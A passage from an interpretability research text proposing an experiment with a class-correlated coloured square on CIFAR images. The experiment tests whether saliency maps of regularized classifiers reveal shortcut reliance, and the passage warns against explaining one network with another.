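Most of the components for such a test already exist. One could add a coloured square to the corner of CIFAR photographs, with a colour that matches the class in, say, 95% of the training images, and make other versions of the dataset with weaker correlations. One would then train standard, score-matched and gradient-norm regularized networks on each version, using several random seeds and penalty strengths to compare networks of similar accuracy.

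The next step is to measure how much each network relies on the square, without using a saliency map. One test would change the square to another class's colour and record the change in log-odds. A second would use images containing only the square, like those of Dembinsky and colleagues. This step is necessary because a map without the square is correct if the penalty has removed the shortcut from the classifier.

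Then one would measure the square's share of the brightness in three maps of the same photographs: the logit gradient, the class-probability gradient and the score from a diffusion model trained on the same images. The score is a control because it contains no information about any particular classifier, so any feature it shares with the logit map could come from the data alone.

The diffusion model would also learn about the square, since the square is part of the images, so a bright square in a logit map would not be enough to show that the map is faithful. A better test is whether the square is brighter in the maps of networks that rely on it more. Suppose three networks are trained on the same images, and recolouring the square lowers their log-odds by 0, 2 and 6. If the square accounts for 1%, 5% and 15% of the brightness of their logit maps, the maps reflect how much each network relies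 on it. If it accounts for about 4% in all three, and 4% in the diffusion model's map, the logit maps mostly reflect the images.

The main outcomes for a penalised network would be as follows:

| Recolouring changes the answer | Square in the logit map | Square in the class-probability map | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bright | Bright | Both maps reveal the shortcut |
| Yes | Dim | Bright | The part common to all logits hides the shortcut |
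| Yes | Dim | Dim | The response is flat near the photograph, so both gradients miss it |
| No | Dim | Dim | The classifier no longer uses the shortcut |
| No | Bright | Dim | The logit map shows the density model |

The third row is the radiograph tag case described earlier. Measuring the classifier's reaction to both small noise on the square and a full change of its colour would identify this case.

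The size of the square should vary too, because the squared-gradient term in both penalties penalizes small shortcuts more heavily. Suppose a shortcut has to change a logit by 6, the response is linear, and each of the shortcut's pixel values changes by 1. If the shortcut occupies a single pixel value, the gradient there must be 6, and its square is 36. If it is spread evenly over 100 values, the gradient at each need only be 0.06, and the squares add up to 0.36. At the weight used in the main CIFAR experiment, the term would add 0.018 to the loss in the first case and 0.00018 in the second. A penalty might therefore stop the classifier from relying on a tiny mark but not on a large feature such as a lawn.

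### A different map or a different classifier

The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 shows that the penalties change the classifier somewhat, but it is harder to say whether they change which features it uses. Adversarial training altered how the BlockMNIST networks responded to small changes, but the networks relied on the digit whether or not they were trained this way. In the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, the training images influenced what the network used more than the penalties on its maps did.

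Score matching does not specifically discourage the network from using a shortcut that is common in the data, such as the grass around dogs, because a better density model will include the grass. Only the squared-gradient term or features that classification and density modelling share could reduce the network's reliance on it, and the loss does not guarantee that they will.

If the penalty does stop an arthritis classifier from relying on the hospital's tag, the new network's map correctly shows the knee. If the hospital puts the new network into use, both the classifier and the map have improved, though perhaps with some loss of accuracy. But if the hospital keeps the original network and uses the new one only to explain it, the new map will hide the original's reliance on the tag.

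Two networks can make similar predictions using different features, so similar predictions alone don't justify using one network to explain the other. If a tag on knee radiographs matches the diagnosis in 95% of them, a network that reads only the tag will agree 95% of the time with one that diagnoses every knee correctly. A test could distinguish the two networks by removing the tag from the same radiographs and comparing how much each network's log-odds change.
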